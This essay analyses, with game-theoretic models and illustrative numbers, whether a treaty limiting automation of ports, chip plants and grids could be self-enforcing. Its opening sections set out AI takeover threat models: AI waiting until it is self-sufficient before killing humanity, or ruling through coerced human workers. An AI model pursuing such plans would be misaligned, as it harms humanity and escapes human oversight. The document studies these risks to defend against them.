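# Could a treaty limiting the automation of critical infrastructure enforce itself?

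## Why limit automation, and why a treaty would have to enforce itself

An automation limit is a rule that certain steps in running critical infrastructure must be done by people. Critical infrastructure means the physical systems a society cannot run without, such as ports, railways, power grids, mines and chip plants. Dockworkers' unions bargain for such limits to protect jobs. Some people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence want them to guard against an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. They expect a takeover to be harder while the machinery that AI runs on still needs people to keep it going.

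One country's limit on automation might achieve little if its neighbours automated everything, so an effective limit may require a treaty. No world authority could force states to sign or keep the treaty, so it would have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party would prefer to join and keep it without being forced. Economists developed much of the theory of such agreements for environmental treaties, and nobody appears to have published a model that applies it to automation. The model here is therefore new, though built from existing theory, and its numbers are illustrative inputs, not estimates.

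### What a limit would ask of a port and a chip plant

Port automation comes in degrees. *Port Infrastructure* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, distinguishes semi-automated equipment, where a worker in the cabin or at a remote desk guides a container through the last inches, from fully automated equipment, which needs no human intervention. Terminals usually start with their truck gates, which are cheap to automate, and automate their cranes later. A treaty could set its limit at any of these stages.

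On the US East and Gulf coasts, the dockworkers' new contract sets the limit just short of full automation. Employers may not install equipment "devoid of human interaction", according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*, which described the contract before the union's members voted on it. The two sides must agree on any new technology or go to arbitration. This still allows a lot of automation. At a terminal in Bayonne, New Jersey, cranes travel part of their path with no human input, and workers lift and place the containers by video feed, sometimes with several cranes to one worker. *Done Deal* (Schuler, 2025) reported that the contract runs through September 2030.

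The West Coast contract, by contrast, accepts "fully mechanized and robotic-operated marine terminals", as quoted in the Pacific Maritime Association's *Technology Automation Fact Sheet 5* (2025). CBS News counts three fully automated terminals there, one in Long Beach and two in Los Angeles. If the United States adopted the East Coast rule nationwide, those three would have to return work to people.

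A chip plant is harder to write a rule for, because outsiders know less about what its workers do. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, guessed that most routine tasks in the plants already run automatically, and that people are there because machines break and individual machines need their own settings. He made this guess in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a published debate with Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do. He added that he did not know the industry well. If he is right, a limit would have to reserve repair and adjustment for people. A restrained state, meaning one that keeps to the limit, would forgo robots that could do this work, while an automating state would buy them.

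A crane operator who only presses a button that software could press may satisfy a labour contract, but an AI system that had seized the terminal could do without that operator. Human workers are an obstacle to such a system only if the work stops when they stop. The limit must therefore cover what equipment a state builds, as well as who sits at the controls. CleanTechnica's *A Better Way To Look At AI Safety* (2025) proposes a related ban on AI control of power generation, gas lines and water treatment, and would rely on the regular inspections of such plants to catch violations. Inspectors would probably find it easier to see whether a crane has a cab than to find out what software a control room is running.

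### The argument from dependence

The safety argument for limiting automation starts with the chips, buildings and power sources that AI systems depend on, all of which wear out. According to *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026), AI without people would have to repair and eventually replace this infrastructure just to avoid powering down. To grow, it would have to mine quartz, turn it into wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and put up new buildings and power sources. Cotra calls AI self-sufficient if it can do all this with no human labour, mental or physical.

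An AI population that killed every human before it was self-sufficient would destroy itself too. If it could plan and had any goal that required it to persist, it would have reason to wait, and how long would depend partly on what people had built. Cotra points out that AI might have the skill to run the whole industrial chain and still not be self-sufficient, because the robots and automated plants were not in place. If everyone died while the power plants still depended on people to build and maintain them, the AI systems might struggle to produce robots before the grid failed. An automation limit is meant to keep AI from having the equipment it would need to support itself, even if it has the skill.

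Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, started out sceptical but identified a similar requirement. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he describes how his team tried to work out how AI could exterminate humanity by nuclear war, engineered disease or greenhouse gases. They found that this would be very hard but could not rule it out. An AI would need four things, including the ability to keep running without human support, because it would still have to kill the last scattered survivors after society had collapsed. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, gives a more optimistic version of the point, in which AI that still depended on people would die out if civilisation fell, and some people would survive.

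All of this concerns extinction, but an AI could take over without causing it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats permanent disempowerment as a separate outcome, in which people lose all meaningful influence over the future but may go on living, even prosperously. Cotra concedes that AI systems could plausibly take over the world and hold it while still relying on people for physical work. Lee thinks it could become possible, a decade or more before robots can do everything, for an AI to make every important decision in a society while people with cameras and earpieces carry out its instructions, though he hopes people would refuse. Every dock and chip plant in such a society might comply with an automation limit. Existential Risk Observatory, replying to the RAND study, observed that an AI that had won control could then build its robots without hurry.

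Given this objection, the limit is a fairly good guard against sudden extinction but a much weaker one against a takeover that keeps its workers alive. The protection that remains in the second case depends on how many people the AI needs. Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people to sustain it. An AI would have trouble coercing or recruiting that many. Once that number falls to thousands or hundreds, she argues, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors might be enough.

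Having people carry out some steps might also keep automation reversible. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a process in which each gain in efficiency deepens dependence on AI, until people would lose their livelihoods if it were switched off. A country whose ports and power plants still had trained crews could switch AI off with less disruption.

### How long AI will go on needing people

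There would be little reason for a treaty to keep AI dependent on human labour if that dependence were going to last a century anyway. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years and possible within five. Lee puts the chance at under 10% within 20 years. His median is 50 years, with a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee bases his case on how slowly machines spread through the physical world. Six years before the debate, he visited a company whose sidewalk robots delivered lunches at a university. The robots worked and needed no technical breakthrough, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown since, but its robots are still not everywhere, and he suspects that maintenance costs and thin profits are the reason. Repair is also his main worry about humanoid robots. He argues that a robot that goes back to the factory every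 week with a worn-out elbow motor is not worth buying, whereas a human body can work for decades. He expects firms to buy cheap specialised machines that do 95 to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest, which would leave people indispensable in many places at once.

Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots are more likely held back by their AI than by their bodies. Factories already make thousands of them a year, perhaps tens of thousands, and better AI could make the existing bodies useful. Lee had allowed that AI might have the necessary mental abilities within ten years, so much of their disagreement is about how fast the physical side can follow, which an automation limit would directly affect.

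They also disagree about tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers have never written down. Lee says that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know some quirk of some machine. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could do the job badly at first and learn by trial and error, as people do. If companies need robots working inside the plants to train AI on this knowledge, a limit that kept robots out would also keep AI from learning some of it.

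Cotra also suggests that AI might become self-sufficient without robots. Very capable AI could direct laboratory research towards tiny, partly biological machines that replicate themselves without today's kind of ports or chip plants. Requiring human steps in the existing infrastructure would then protect nobody. Lee does not dismiss this, but he thinks it might take a new technological paradigm and decades of work. Neither has a measurement that would settle the question. Cotra would like someone to map the whole chain of AI production and count the people it still needs.

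If Lee's forecast is right, states could easily promise a limit for a long time, but it would change little because none of them could remove the last workers anyway. If Cotra's is right, the limit would start to restrict automation within years and would meet strong resistance. She expects AI companies, chip plants and their suppliers to race to automate as soon as AI can do the work, and she doubts that regulation would hold them back for more than a couple of years.

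### Why nobody can compel a state

The East Coast dockworkers can enforce their limit on automation by taking disputes over new equipment to arbitration and by striking when a contract runs out, as they did for three days in October 2024. Governments have no such power over one another. A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and the International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. The UN Security Council can order sanctions, but the United States and China can each veto them, and an automation treaty without those two would leave out the leading AI powers. Other states could still put pressure on a defector, but they would have to be willing to do so and accept the losses themselves.

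Restraint by one state also benefits others, which bear none of the cost. A state that keeps people in its ports and chip plants pays their wages and gives up whatever output the machines would have added. If this lowers the chance of a takeover, it does so for everyone, including the citizens of states that automated, and the restrained state cannot charge them for it. Economists call such a benefit a public good and expect too little of it to be provided, because each provider weighs the full cost against only its own share of the benefit.

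Rivalry between states strengthens the temptation to automate. *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers what happens once robot factories can build more robot factories. It predicts that rival states will compete for the resulting military technologies, and says that a leading nation could quickly gain a decisive advantage over all others. It also says that this faster industrial growth could bring a takeover sooner. Each government would then have a security reason to make investments that could endanger them all.

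### Two games

In game theory, a treaty is self-enforcing only if keeping it is an equilibrium. An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each party, such that no party can gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose two states, A and B, each either restrain themselves or automate. Automating is worth 5 to the state that does it. Each restrained state adds 3 to the safety of both. If both restrain themselves, each gets 3 + 3 = 6. If only B automates, A gets 3 and B gets 3 + 5 = 8. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

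| Prisoners' dilemma | B restrains | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 6, 6 | 3, 8 |
| **A automates** | 8, 3 | 5, 5 |

State A does better by automating, regardless of what B does. It gets 8 rather than 6 if B stays restrained, and 5 rather than 3 if B automates. The same is true for B, so both automate and get 5 each, although both would prefer the 6 they would get from mutual restraint. This is a prisoners' dilemma, and its only equilibrium is mutual automation. The gain from defecting, or automating while the other state stays restrained, is 8 − 6 = 2.

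The same pattern holds for other numbers. Write *g* for the gain from automation and *b* for the safety that one state's restraint gives to each state, itself included. Whatever the other does, automating changes a state's own payoff by *g* − *b*, so a state gains by automating whenever *g* exceeds *b*. Both states are still better off under mutual restraint than if both automate, as long as *g* is less than 2*b*. With *n* identical states the upper bound rises to *nb*, so a dilemma can arise even when each state's restraint adds only a little to the others' safety. How many of the *n* would sign a treaty then depends on which coalitions are stable.

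Now suppose instead that a single automating state is enough to let a takeover happen. Each state still gets a safety benefit of 6, but only if both show restraint.

| Assurance game | B restrains | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 6, 6 | 0, 5 |
| **A automates** | 5, 0 | 5, 5 |

If B restrains, A now prefers to restrain too, since its payoff is 6 rather than 5. If B automates, A prefers to automate. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. It has two equilibria in which each state makes a definite choice: mutual restraint and mutual automation. The gain from defecting is −1, so a state that trusts its partner to restrain has no reason to cheat.

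That trust has to be strong. If A believes that B will restrain with probability *p*, restraint is worth 6*p* on average and automation is worth 5 for certain. A restrains only if *p* is above five-sixths, about 83%. Two governments could both prefer mutual restraint, know this about each other, and still automate because neither is sure enough that the other will restrain.

In the prisoners' dilemma, a treaty must change the payoffs with a penalty or reward worth more than 2 to each state, or neither has a reason to keep it. In the assurance game, each state already does better by keeping the treaty if the other does too, so the treaty needs to provide good evidence that both are restraining themselves, and inspections might be enough for that. Which game the world is in depends on how takeover risk adds up across states.

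## How many states would join: the coalition model

Two states in a prisoners' dilemma either share a treaty or have none. With twenty states, some might restrain themselves while the rest automate. To predict how many would do each, economists usually model the treaty as a game in two stages. Each state first decides whether to sign. The signatories then choose a policy together to get the highest combined payoff, while each outsider does whatever is best for itself. Economists usually assume that signatories keep their word. They also assume that each restrained state makes everyone somewhat safer, as in the prisoners' dilemma but not in the assurance game, and this second assumption matters a great deal for AI takeover.

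### Two conditions borrowed from cartels

The rule for predicting who signs comes from research on price-fixing. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) considers an industry of identical firms, some of which form a cartel and cut their output to raise the price. Firms outside the cartel sell at the same high price without cutting their output, so they always earn more than the members. The economist George Stigler had noticed the same problem with mergers, writing in 1950 that a firm promoting one could expect "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation" from its rivals.

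A firm that leaves a cartel weakens it, which lowers the price at which the firm will then have to sell, so a member may earn more by staying. D'Aspremont and colleagues therefore set two conditions for a stable coalition. The cartel must be internally stable, meaning that no member would earn more by leaving, given the resulting fall in price. It must also be externally stable, meaning that no outsider would earn more by joining.

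They proved that an industry with a finite number of firms always has at least one stable cartel. One can be found by starting with a single firm and adding others for as long as the next one gains by joining. In their worked example, the stable cartel has three firms no matter how large the industry is. If firms are so small that one departure has no effect on the price, no cartel is stable. Likewise, a state would have no reason to stay in an automation treaty if it thought its departure would change nothing.

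Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco, in 1993, and Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, applied these conditions to countries that share a polluted environment. Treaty members pay for the cleanup, and outsiders benefit without paying. According to the review in Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, only two or three countries typically join without some extra incentive. Barrett concluded that treaties can do little when many countries share the resource, and he reached the same conclusion with a second model, in which countries interact repeatedly and can punish one another.

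### The 20-state example

Suppose there are 20 identical states. The numbers are again illustrative inputs, not estimates. Automation is worth 5 to the state that does it. Each restrained state adds 2 to the safety of all 20, itself included. There may also be a rivalry transfer, *d*, which each automating state takes from each restrained state, perhaps by winning some of its shipping trade. If *k* states are restrained, the payoffs are:

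- for a restrained state, 2*k* − *d*(20 − *k*)
- for an automating state, 2*k* + 5 + *dk*

Each state does better by automating, whatever the others do. If a restrained state switches to automation while the others don't change, it gains 5 from automation and loses 2 in safety. It also stops losing *d* to each automating state and starts taking *d* from each restrained one, a further gain of 19*d*. The total gain from defecting is therefore 3 + 19*d*, which is 3 without rivalry and 22 with a rivalry transfer of 1. Without a treaty, all 20 states automate and get 5 each, although they would get 40 each if they all restrained themselves.

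Without rivalry, the stable coalition has three members. Signatories decide together whether to restrain automation, comparing what each would get with the 5 each would get if everyone automated. Two restrained states would get only 4 each, so they would give up restraint. Three would get 6 each, so they would go ahead. If one of the three then left, the other two would give up restraint and the state that left would get 5 instead of 6, so it stays. The outsiders already get 11 each and would get only 8 by joining, so they stay out. A treaty of four would lose a member, because a state that left would get 11 instead of 8 while the other three carried on.

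With a rivalry transfer of 1, eight restrained states would get only 4 each (16 in safety less 12 lost to the automating states) and would abandon restraint. Nine would get 7 each, so the stable coalition now has nine members.

| | No rivalry (*d* = 0) | Rivalry (*d* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from defecting | 3 | 22 |
| Size of the stable coalition | 3 | 9 |
| Payoff to each member | 6 | 7 |
| Payoff to each outsider | 11 | 32 |
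| Total for all 20 states | 205 | 415 |
| Total if nobody restrains | 100 | 100 |
| Total if everybody restrains | 800 | 800 |

Outsiders receive a higher payoff than members, by 5 without rivalry and by 25 with it. Transfers between states cancel out in the world total, so each additional restrained state raises the world's payoff by 35, which is the 40 it adds in safety minus the 5 it gives up. Three restrained states achieve 105 of a possible improvement of 700, and nine achieve 315.

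This is a special case of the model in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998). In that model, the size of the stable coalition is the next whole number above what a restrained state gives up compared with an outsider, divided by what it gains from each restrained state. Without rivalry, this is 5/2 = 2.5, so three states sign, and with rivalry it is 25/3 ≈ 8.3, so nine sign. Barrett also points out that deciding whether to sign is a game of chicken, since each state would like others to do the restraining but would rather sign than see the treaty collapse. The model predicts how many states sign, but not which ones.

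### Why nine members are not simply better than three

The total payoff is higher with nine members, but rivalry enlarges the treaty only because it makes smaller treaties useless to their members. If only eight states restrained themselves, each would be worse off than with no treaty, so no state would want to join unless it was sure that eight others would. A minimum-participation clause, which brings a treaty into force only once enough states have joined, could deal with this. Barrett interprets the size of the stable coalition as the number of members that such a clause would require.

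A clause requiring all 20 states would get them all to sign only if each believed that its refusal would stop the treaty. But if one state refused, the other 19 would get 37 each by going ahead without it and 5 each by giving up. They would therefore rewrite the clause, and the state holding out could foresee this. With a threshold of nine, the threat to give up is believable because eight states would prefer to automate.

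The nine-member treaty is also more sensitive to doubt. A member stays because it expects the other eight to stop restraining themselves if it leaves. If they carried on instead, out of principle or because their parliaments are slow, it would get 29 by leaving. A member therefore does better on average by leaving if it puts the chance of this above one in 12, compared with one in four in the three-member treaty without rivalry.

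Secret cheating would be even more tempting. Barrett argues that a treaty that deters states from leaving needs no separate means of making them comply, because the worst a signatory can do is act as it would if it left. But he assumes that states can see what the others do. A signatory that automated a power grid's control room without anyone noticing would collect the 29, and the other eight would have no reason to give up on the treaty. A limit on visible equipment such as crane cabs would be less vulnerable to secret cheating than a limit on software.

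If the rivalry transfer rises above 33, the only stable coalition has all 20 members, because even a coalition of 19 would abandon the limits. The model then predicts perfect cooperation, but few governments would trust such a treaty, because each state would gain more than 600 by automating if the others kept to the limits.

A large coalition can also mean that each member gives up a lot by limiting automation. *Participation Games and international environmental agreements* (Karp and Simon, 2012) shows that in a simple version of the model, reducing this sacrifice can shrink the coalition. The same happens in the 20-state example without rivalry. If automation were worth 3 instead of 5, two states would be enough to make restraint worthwhile, so the stable coalition would have two members. The treaty would then raise the world's total payoff by 74 instead of 105. Better tools for human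 dockworkers could therefore shrink the coalition if they reduced the advantage of full automation without eliminating it.

### Large gains and small treaties

Barrett found that self-enforcing treaties attract many members only when there is little to gain from cooperating. The table shows this for the 20-state example without rivalry, varying only the safety benefit from each restrained state.

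| Safety benefit per restrained state | Size of the stable coalition | Possible improvement | Improvement secured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17 | 20 | 17 |
| 1 | 6 | 300 | 90 |
| 2 | 3 | 700 | 105 |
| 4 | 2 | 1,500 | 150 |

When each state's restraint does a lot of good, even a small group of states finds restraint worthwhile. The other states leave because they know this group will carry on without them. When each state's restraint does little good, only a large group finds it worthwhile, and members stay because each knows the group would give up if it left. As the stakes rise, the benefit the treaty secures grows slightly in absolute terms, but the benefit it fails to secure grows from 3 to 1,350.

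If the benefit is above 5, each state would restrain itself even if nobody else did. Barrett argues that this was true of the ban on ozone-destroying chemicals, at least for industrial countries, each of which would have wanted a ban on its own. Cooperating therefore added little to the ban's large benefits. The same would be true of an automation limit if governments believed that automating their infrastructure put their own citizens in enough danger.

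Rivalry is an exception to the pattern. It increased the coalition from three states to nine, but the possible improvement stayed at 700 because rivalry only moves payoffs between states.

Barrett's pessimism also depends on how the cost of restraint rises. In the 20-state example, a state either restrains itself or does not. In much of the environmental literature, countries choose how far to go, and each further step costs more than the last. Karp and Simon explain why this so often produces a coalition of three. Suppose a country becomes the *n*th member. It first raises its effort to the existing members' level, which costs it more than it gets back. All *n* members then do a little more because they now take one more country's welfare into account, which benefits the new member. If the cost of each further step rises at a steady rate, the loss can be drawn as a triangle of height *n*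 − 2 and the benefit as a triangle of the same shape with a height of 1. The benefit is at least as large as the loss only if *n* is 3 or less.

If the cost of each additional step rises at an increasing rate, the stable coalition has at most two members. But Karp and Simon show that if this cost levels off beyond some point, a treaty of any size can be stable, including one with every country. Members of a large treaty then respond strongly to a new member, because doing more costs them little. Costs might level off when countries switch technologies, such as from gas to solar power. Similarly, once a port has bought cranes with cabs and trained the crews, reserving a few more tasks for people may be cheap. Nobody has measured whether the costs of an automation limit follow this pattern, and Karp and Simon warn that small changes in the numbers can determine whether a large treaty is stable.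 In one of their examples, the treaty of three also remains stable alongside the larger one.

Santiago Rubio and Alistair Ulph changed the model in two other ways, which Grabisch and colleagues review. In their 2006 version, signatories move first and outsiders respond. This makes no difference in the 20-state example, where an outsider does best by automating no matter what the signatories do. In their 2007 version, which is more relevant, countries decide again in each period whether to belong, and the size of the coalition changes as pollution builds up. Automated plants and robots would build up too, so the number of states willing to stay in a treaty could be quite different ten years after it was signed.

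### Unequal states and side payments

Real states differ, and some could pay others to join. Singer and Musacchio (2010) applied the theory to space debris to see what this would achieve. Their paper, *Model of an International Environmental Agreement Among Asymmetric Nations Applied to Debris*, models a treaty under which nations would bring their satellites down at the end of their working lives. Each nation pays the whole cost of removing its own satellites, while everyone who launches benefits from the cleaner orbit in proportion to how much they launch.

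They created 12 nations from real launch records and had a computer check all 4,096 possible coalitions. Of these, 1,280 were stable if members could pay one another. The best stable coalition had six members, the three largest launchers and the three smallest, and achieved 46% of the removals and 63% of the payoff possible under full cooperation. Their launch figures imply that the nations would have achieved about 19% of the removals without a treaty. The largest launcher, with a third of all launches, paid the other five members to do more than they would have chosen to. The largest stable coalition had eight members but achieved only 30% of the removals, so here too the number of signatories is a poor measure of success.

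Singer and Musacchio call this a proof of concept, and some of their inputs are rough. But it shows that a state with a lot to gain can hold a useful coalition together by paying for it. An automation treaty might have such a state if one country feared takeover much more than the others did, or if a few countries would lose little by giving up automation.

Among identical states, payments work only if some states are already committed to restraint. If three states in the 20-state example without rivalry promised to restrain themselves whatever happened, they could pay each of the other 17 slightly more than the 3 it would gain by defecting. All 20 would then restrain themselves, and each of the three would have about 23 left after the payments, compared with 6 in a treaty of their own. With a rivalry transfer of 1, nine committed states could pay the other 11 states 22 each and still be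 better off.

But no authority can hold those three states to their promise. If one of them left and the rest carried on, it would save its payments and get 43. Without the promise, payments cannot bring in even a fourth member. Four members would have 32 to share, but each could get 11 by leaving, so keeping them all in would take 44.

Differences between states can also enlarge a treaty without improving it much. Grabisch and colleagues describe work by Pavlova and de Zeeuw in which large coalitions of unequal countries are stable only if they include countries that contribute little. An automation treaty could likewise collect signatures from dozens of states that have no chip plants and could not afford robotic ports. But only a few states might matter. A treaty about the most advanced chip plants would concern far fewer than 20 states, and a coalition of three could include most of them.

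### Farsighted states and several treaties

In the standard model, a state thinking of leaving the coalition considers what the remaining members would do next as a group, but not whether more of them would leave too. *Self-Enforcing Climate Coalitions for Farsighted Countries* (Vosooghi, Arvaniti and van der Ploeg, 2022) treats this as short-sighted. In its model, countries predict the whole chain of departures and leave only if they would be better off at the end of it.

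Foresight makes larger treaties stable in the 20-state example. Without rivalry, a member of a six-state treaty gets 12 and could get 15 by leaving if the other five stayed. But states would keep leaving until only three members remained, and the first state to leave would then get 11. If it can foresee this, it stays. The same reasoning makes treaties of 9, 12, 15 and 18 stable. With a rivalry transfer of 1, treaties of 9 and 18 are stable. In both cases, the largest stable treaty has 18 members and raises the world's total payoff to 730 out of a possible 800.

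Vosooghi and colleagues put farsighted countries into a model of the world economy and climate and found much larger coalitions than usual. In a simplified version with very patient governments and fewer than 78 countries, coalition sizes follow a sequence in which each number is the sum of the three before it. Sakamoto and Traeger, in *Self-enforcing stable sets*, also predict substantially larger climate coalitions if countries are farsighted, and say this fits what countries actually do.

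An automation treaty may not be able to rely on foresight. With rivalry, a member of an 18-state treaty gets 34, and could get 56 by leaving for as long as the other 17 stayed. A farsighted member would stay because it would expect eight more states to follow it out, after which it would get only 32. But a government facing an election in two years might take the 56 and let its successor deal with the consequences. It might also doubt that any others would leave. Foresight also makes a large treaty possible without making it likely, because the treaty of three in the case without rivalry is still stable even if every state is farsighted.

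Vosooghi and colleagues also drop the assumption that there can be only one treaty, so coalitions of different sizes can exist side by side in their model. This helps in the 20-state example. Suppose there is no rivalry and 18 states form six treaties of three. Each member gets 36. If one left, its two partners would give up and the other five treaties would continue, so it would get 35. It therefore stays, and it has to predict only what its two partners would do. With a rivalry transfer of 1, two treaties of nine would work the same way.

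This seems the most promising reply for an automation limit. Neighbouring countries whose ports compete for the same ships could start with their own treaty, without waiting for a global agreement. But the margin in the example is thin, 36 against 35, and each group of three would prefer another group to go first.

### Shallow but broad terms

Actual treaties have many more members than the standard model predicts. Harstad notes in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* that the average environmental agreement has 25 member countries and some have well over a hundred. Economists call this mismatch the paradox of international agreements.

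One explanation is that widely signed treaties require very little. After about 150 countries had signed the 1992 conventions on climate and biological diversity, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization asked whether such agreements achieved full cooperation or only recorded what countries would have done anyway. A treaty that banned only forms of automation that no state wanted would get 20 signatures out of 20 and have no effect.

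Milder terms do not necessarily bring in more members either. In the 20-state example without rivalry, if the limit were half as strict, each member would give up 2.5 and add 1 to every state's safety. Three members would still be enough to make the limit worthwhile, so the stable coalition would still have three members and would achieve half as much.

Harstad and Kessler (2024), in *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties*, have a more hopeful explanation of why countries join. A government often wants its successors to protect the environment but puts off the cost while it is in office itself. A treaty lets it bind those successors. In their model the number of members, *m*, can be as high as

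*m* ≤ 2 + √(1 + (1 − *β*²) / *s*²)

where *s* is the harm that a country's pollution does to each other country, divided by the harm it does at home. The number *β* measures the bias towards the present. A government with a *β* of 0.8 marks down everything in the future by a fifth, on top of ordinary discounting. If there is no bias, *β* is 1 and the limit is the familiar three. If *β* is 0.8 and the harm abroad is a tenth of the harm at home, the limit is eight. If the harm is the same everywhere, it falls back to three.

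They also prove that, in their model, every country would be better off with some shallow but broad treaty than with a deep but narrow one. Whether this applies to automation depends on how much of the benefit of limiting it goes to the country that does so. Every country would share the protection against a global takeover, which brings the limit back to about three signatories. But if trained crews made it easier to switch AI off, most of that benefit would go to the country that kept them. A government that valued this, and expected its successor to dismiss the crews to save money, would have a reason to sign even if few others did.

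A treaty can also attract more members by leaving some things unregulated. Harstad considers climate treaties that limit emissions but do not say how much each country must invest in green technology. If a country refuses to join, the others sign only a short agreement while they wait for it to come back. During a short agreement nobody wants to invest much, because the countries with the best technology will have to make the largest cuts in the next one. The lack of investment hurts everyone, including the country that refused, so it has a stronger reason to join. This threat can make large coalitions stable. An automation treaty could work the same way if it limited robots but let states decide how much to invest in making human-run ports productive. The threat would be weaker, though, if a state outside the treaty benefited little from the others' investments.

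Leaving could also carry a direct cost. Grabisch and colleagues find that such a cost can make stable coalitions larger, and mention that Canada left the Kyoto Protocol and the United States left the Paris Agreement. In the 20-state example, if there is no rivalry, an exit cost above 3 would hold all 20 states together. With a rivalry transfer of 1, the exit cost would have to be above 22. The remaining members would have to impose it, through trade penalties or by dropping their own limits on automation.

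## Which punishments are credible

States that run ports and chip plants deal with one another for decades, so the members of an automation treaty would have many chances to punish a defector. Each could make its own restraint depend on what the others did the year before. Game theorists call this kind of recurring interaction a repeated game. In such a game, the threat of punishment can keep members compliant if they care enough about the future and would carry out the threat, which is the harder condition to meet.

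### Threatening to abandon the treaty

The simplest threat is that if any state automates, all the others will abandon the limit for good. In the 20-state example with a rivalry transfer of 1, each state gets 40 a year as long as all of them restrain themselves. A state that automates alone gets 62 a year until the others respond, and 5 a year from then on. Whether this puts it off depends on its discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that it gives to a payoff one period later. The threat works if

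discount factor ≥ (62 − 40) / (62 − 5) = 22/57 ≈ 0.39

Almost any government would meet this condition. The threat would deter a government that discounted the future by 5% a year, even if the other governments took 19 years to notice the defection and respond.

*The economics of international agreements* (1995), a study for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), uses the same formula. In its model of pollution, full cooperation requires a discount factor of at least one-half, no matter how many countries take part. Game theorists have proved many similar results, known as folk theorems, which show that any number of players can sustain full cooperation if they are patient enough. These theorems seem to contradict the finding that only a few states would sign.

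After a defection, all 20 states, including the defector, would get 5 a year for ever under the punishment, but could get 40 a year by starting again, so they would agree to cancel it. A state that foresaw this would automate, collect its 62, and wait for the others to cancel the punishment. Barrett therefore adds a requirement, missing from the folk theorems, that the states that have to carry out a punishment must not prefer, as a group, to cancel it. A punishment that meets this requirement is called renegotiation-proof.

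Tit for tat, in which each side copies the other's last move, has a similar weakness. In the two-state prisoners' dilemma, mutual restraint gives each state 6 per round. If B automates once and then returns to restraint, tit for tat requires A to automate in reply. B then copies A, and the two take turns automating. A would get 8 and 3 alternately, or 5.5 on average, so a patient state would rather overlook the lapse and get 6.

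### Eight punishers instead of nineteen

In *Literature Review of Repeated Game Analyses on International Environmental Agreements*, Fujita and Takashima (2016) describe Froyn and Hovi's 2008 solution to the problem, in which only some of the other states punish a defector. In the 20-state example, eight states would punish the defector by automating for one period, while the defector returned to restraint alongside the other 11. After that, all 20 would show restraint again.

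With 12 states restrained, each of the eight punishers gets 41: 24 from safety, 5 from automation and 12 taken from the restrained states. They would get 40 if they cancelled the punishment, so they carry it out. The defector gained 22 by automating, but the punishment leaves it with 16 instead of 40, a loss of 24. Defecting therefore makes it no better off if its discount factor is at least 22/24, or about 0.92. Under the same condition, the defector has a reason to accept the punishment, because automating again would gain it another 22 but lose it another 24 one period later.

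Eight is the only number of punishers that works:

| Number of punishers | Payoff to each punisher (40 if they cancel) | Later loss to the defector (gain was 22) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 44 | 21 | Too weak to deter |
| 8 | 41 | 24 | Works if states are patient |
| 9 | 38 | 27 | Punishers would cancel |
| 19 | 8 | 57 | Punishers would cancel |

The required discount factor of 0.92 covers the whole time between the defection and the response. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the scheme fails if detection and response together take more than about 1.8 years. At 10%, the limit is 11 months. These limits are short largely because of rivalry. Without it, two punishers would be enough, the discount factor would need to be only 0.75, and the scheme could work with a delay of almost six years at the 5% rate.

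Climate treaties have had longer delays than 1.8 years. The Kyoto Protocol's first commitment period lasted five years, and Fujita and Takashima note that under its accounting rules, a violation would come to light no earlier than two or three years after the period ended. They also report that Asheim and Holtsmark showed long delays may allow only a shallow agreement. Under an automation treaty, the response could be slow even if inspectors spotted the violation on the first day. Eight states would first have to automate their own ports and plants, and ordering cranes and rebuilding a container yard might take longer than 1.8 years.

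Inspectors would also have to be very reliable. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) adds to a similar model the chance that a violation goes unnoticed. If periods last a year and states discount the future by 5%, the eight-state punishment deters only if inspectors catch at least 96% of violations. The threat of permanent collapse would work with a detection rate of about 3%, if states believed it. A longer punishment would not make up for less reliable inspection. A defector facing two periods of punishment instead of one would be more tempted to automate again when the punishment was due, and the discount factor would have to be at least 0.96.

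The 11 states that neither defected nor punished have the best reason to object, because they also drop from 40 to 16. Their loss does not make the punishment fail the usual test for renegotiation-proofness, which requires only that cancelling the punishment would not benefit everyone. But the 11 could offer each punisher 2 to call it off, which would cost each of the 11 about 1.5 and save it 24. If members can pay one another, even this punishment may not be credible.

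### The number of members matters again

Barrett's second model of 1994 is as discouraging as his first. It also requires punishments to be renegotiation-proof, which means that the punishers must do better by punishing than by letting the matter drop. In the 20-state example, this condition can fail if a treaty has too many members and all of them are expected to punish. Suppose the punishment is that every other member automates for one period while the defector restrains itself. In a treaty of nine, the eight punishers would get 8 each by punishing and 7 each by letting the matter drop, so they would punish. In a treaty of ten, they would get 8 each by punishing and 10 each by letting the matter drop, so they would not.

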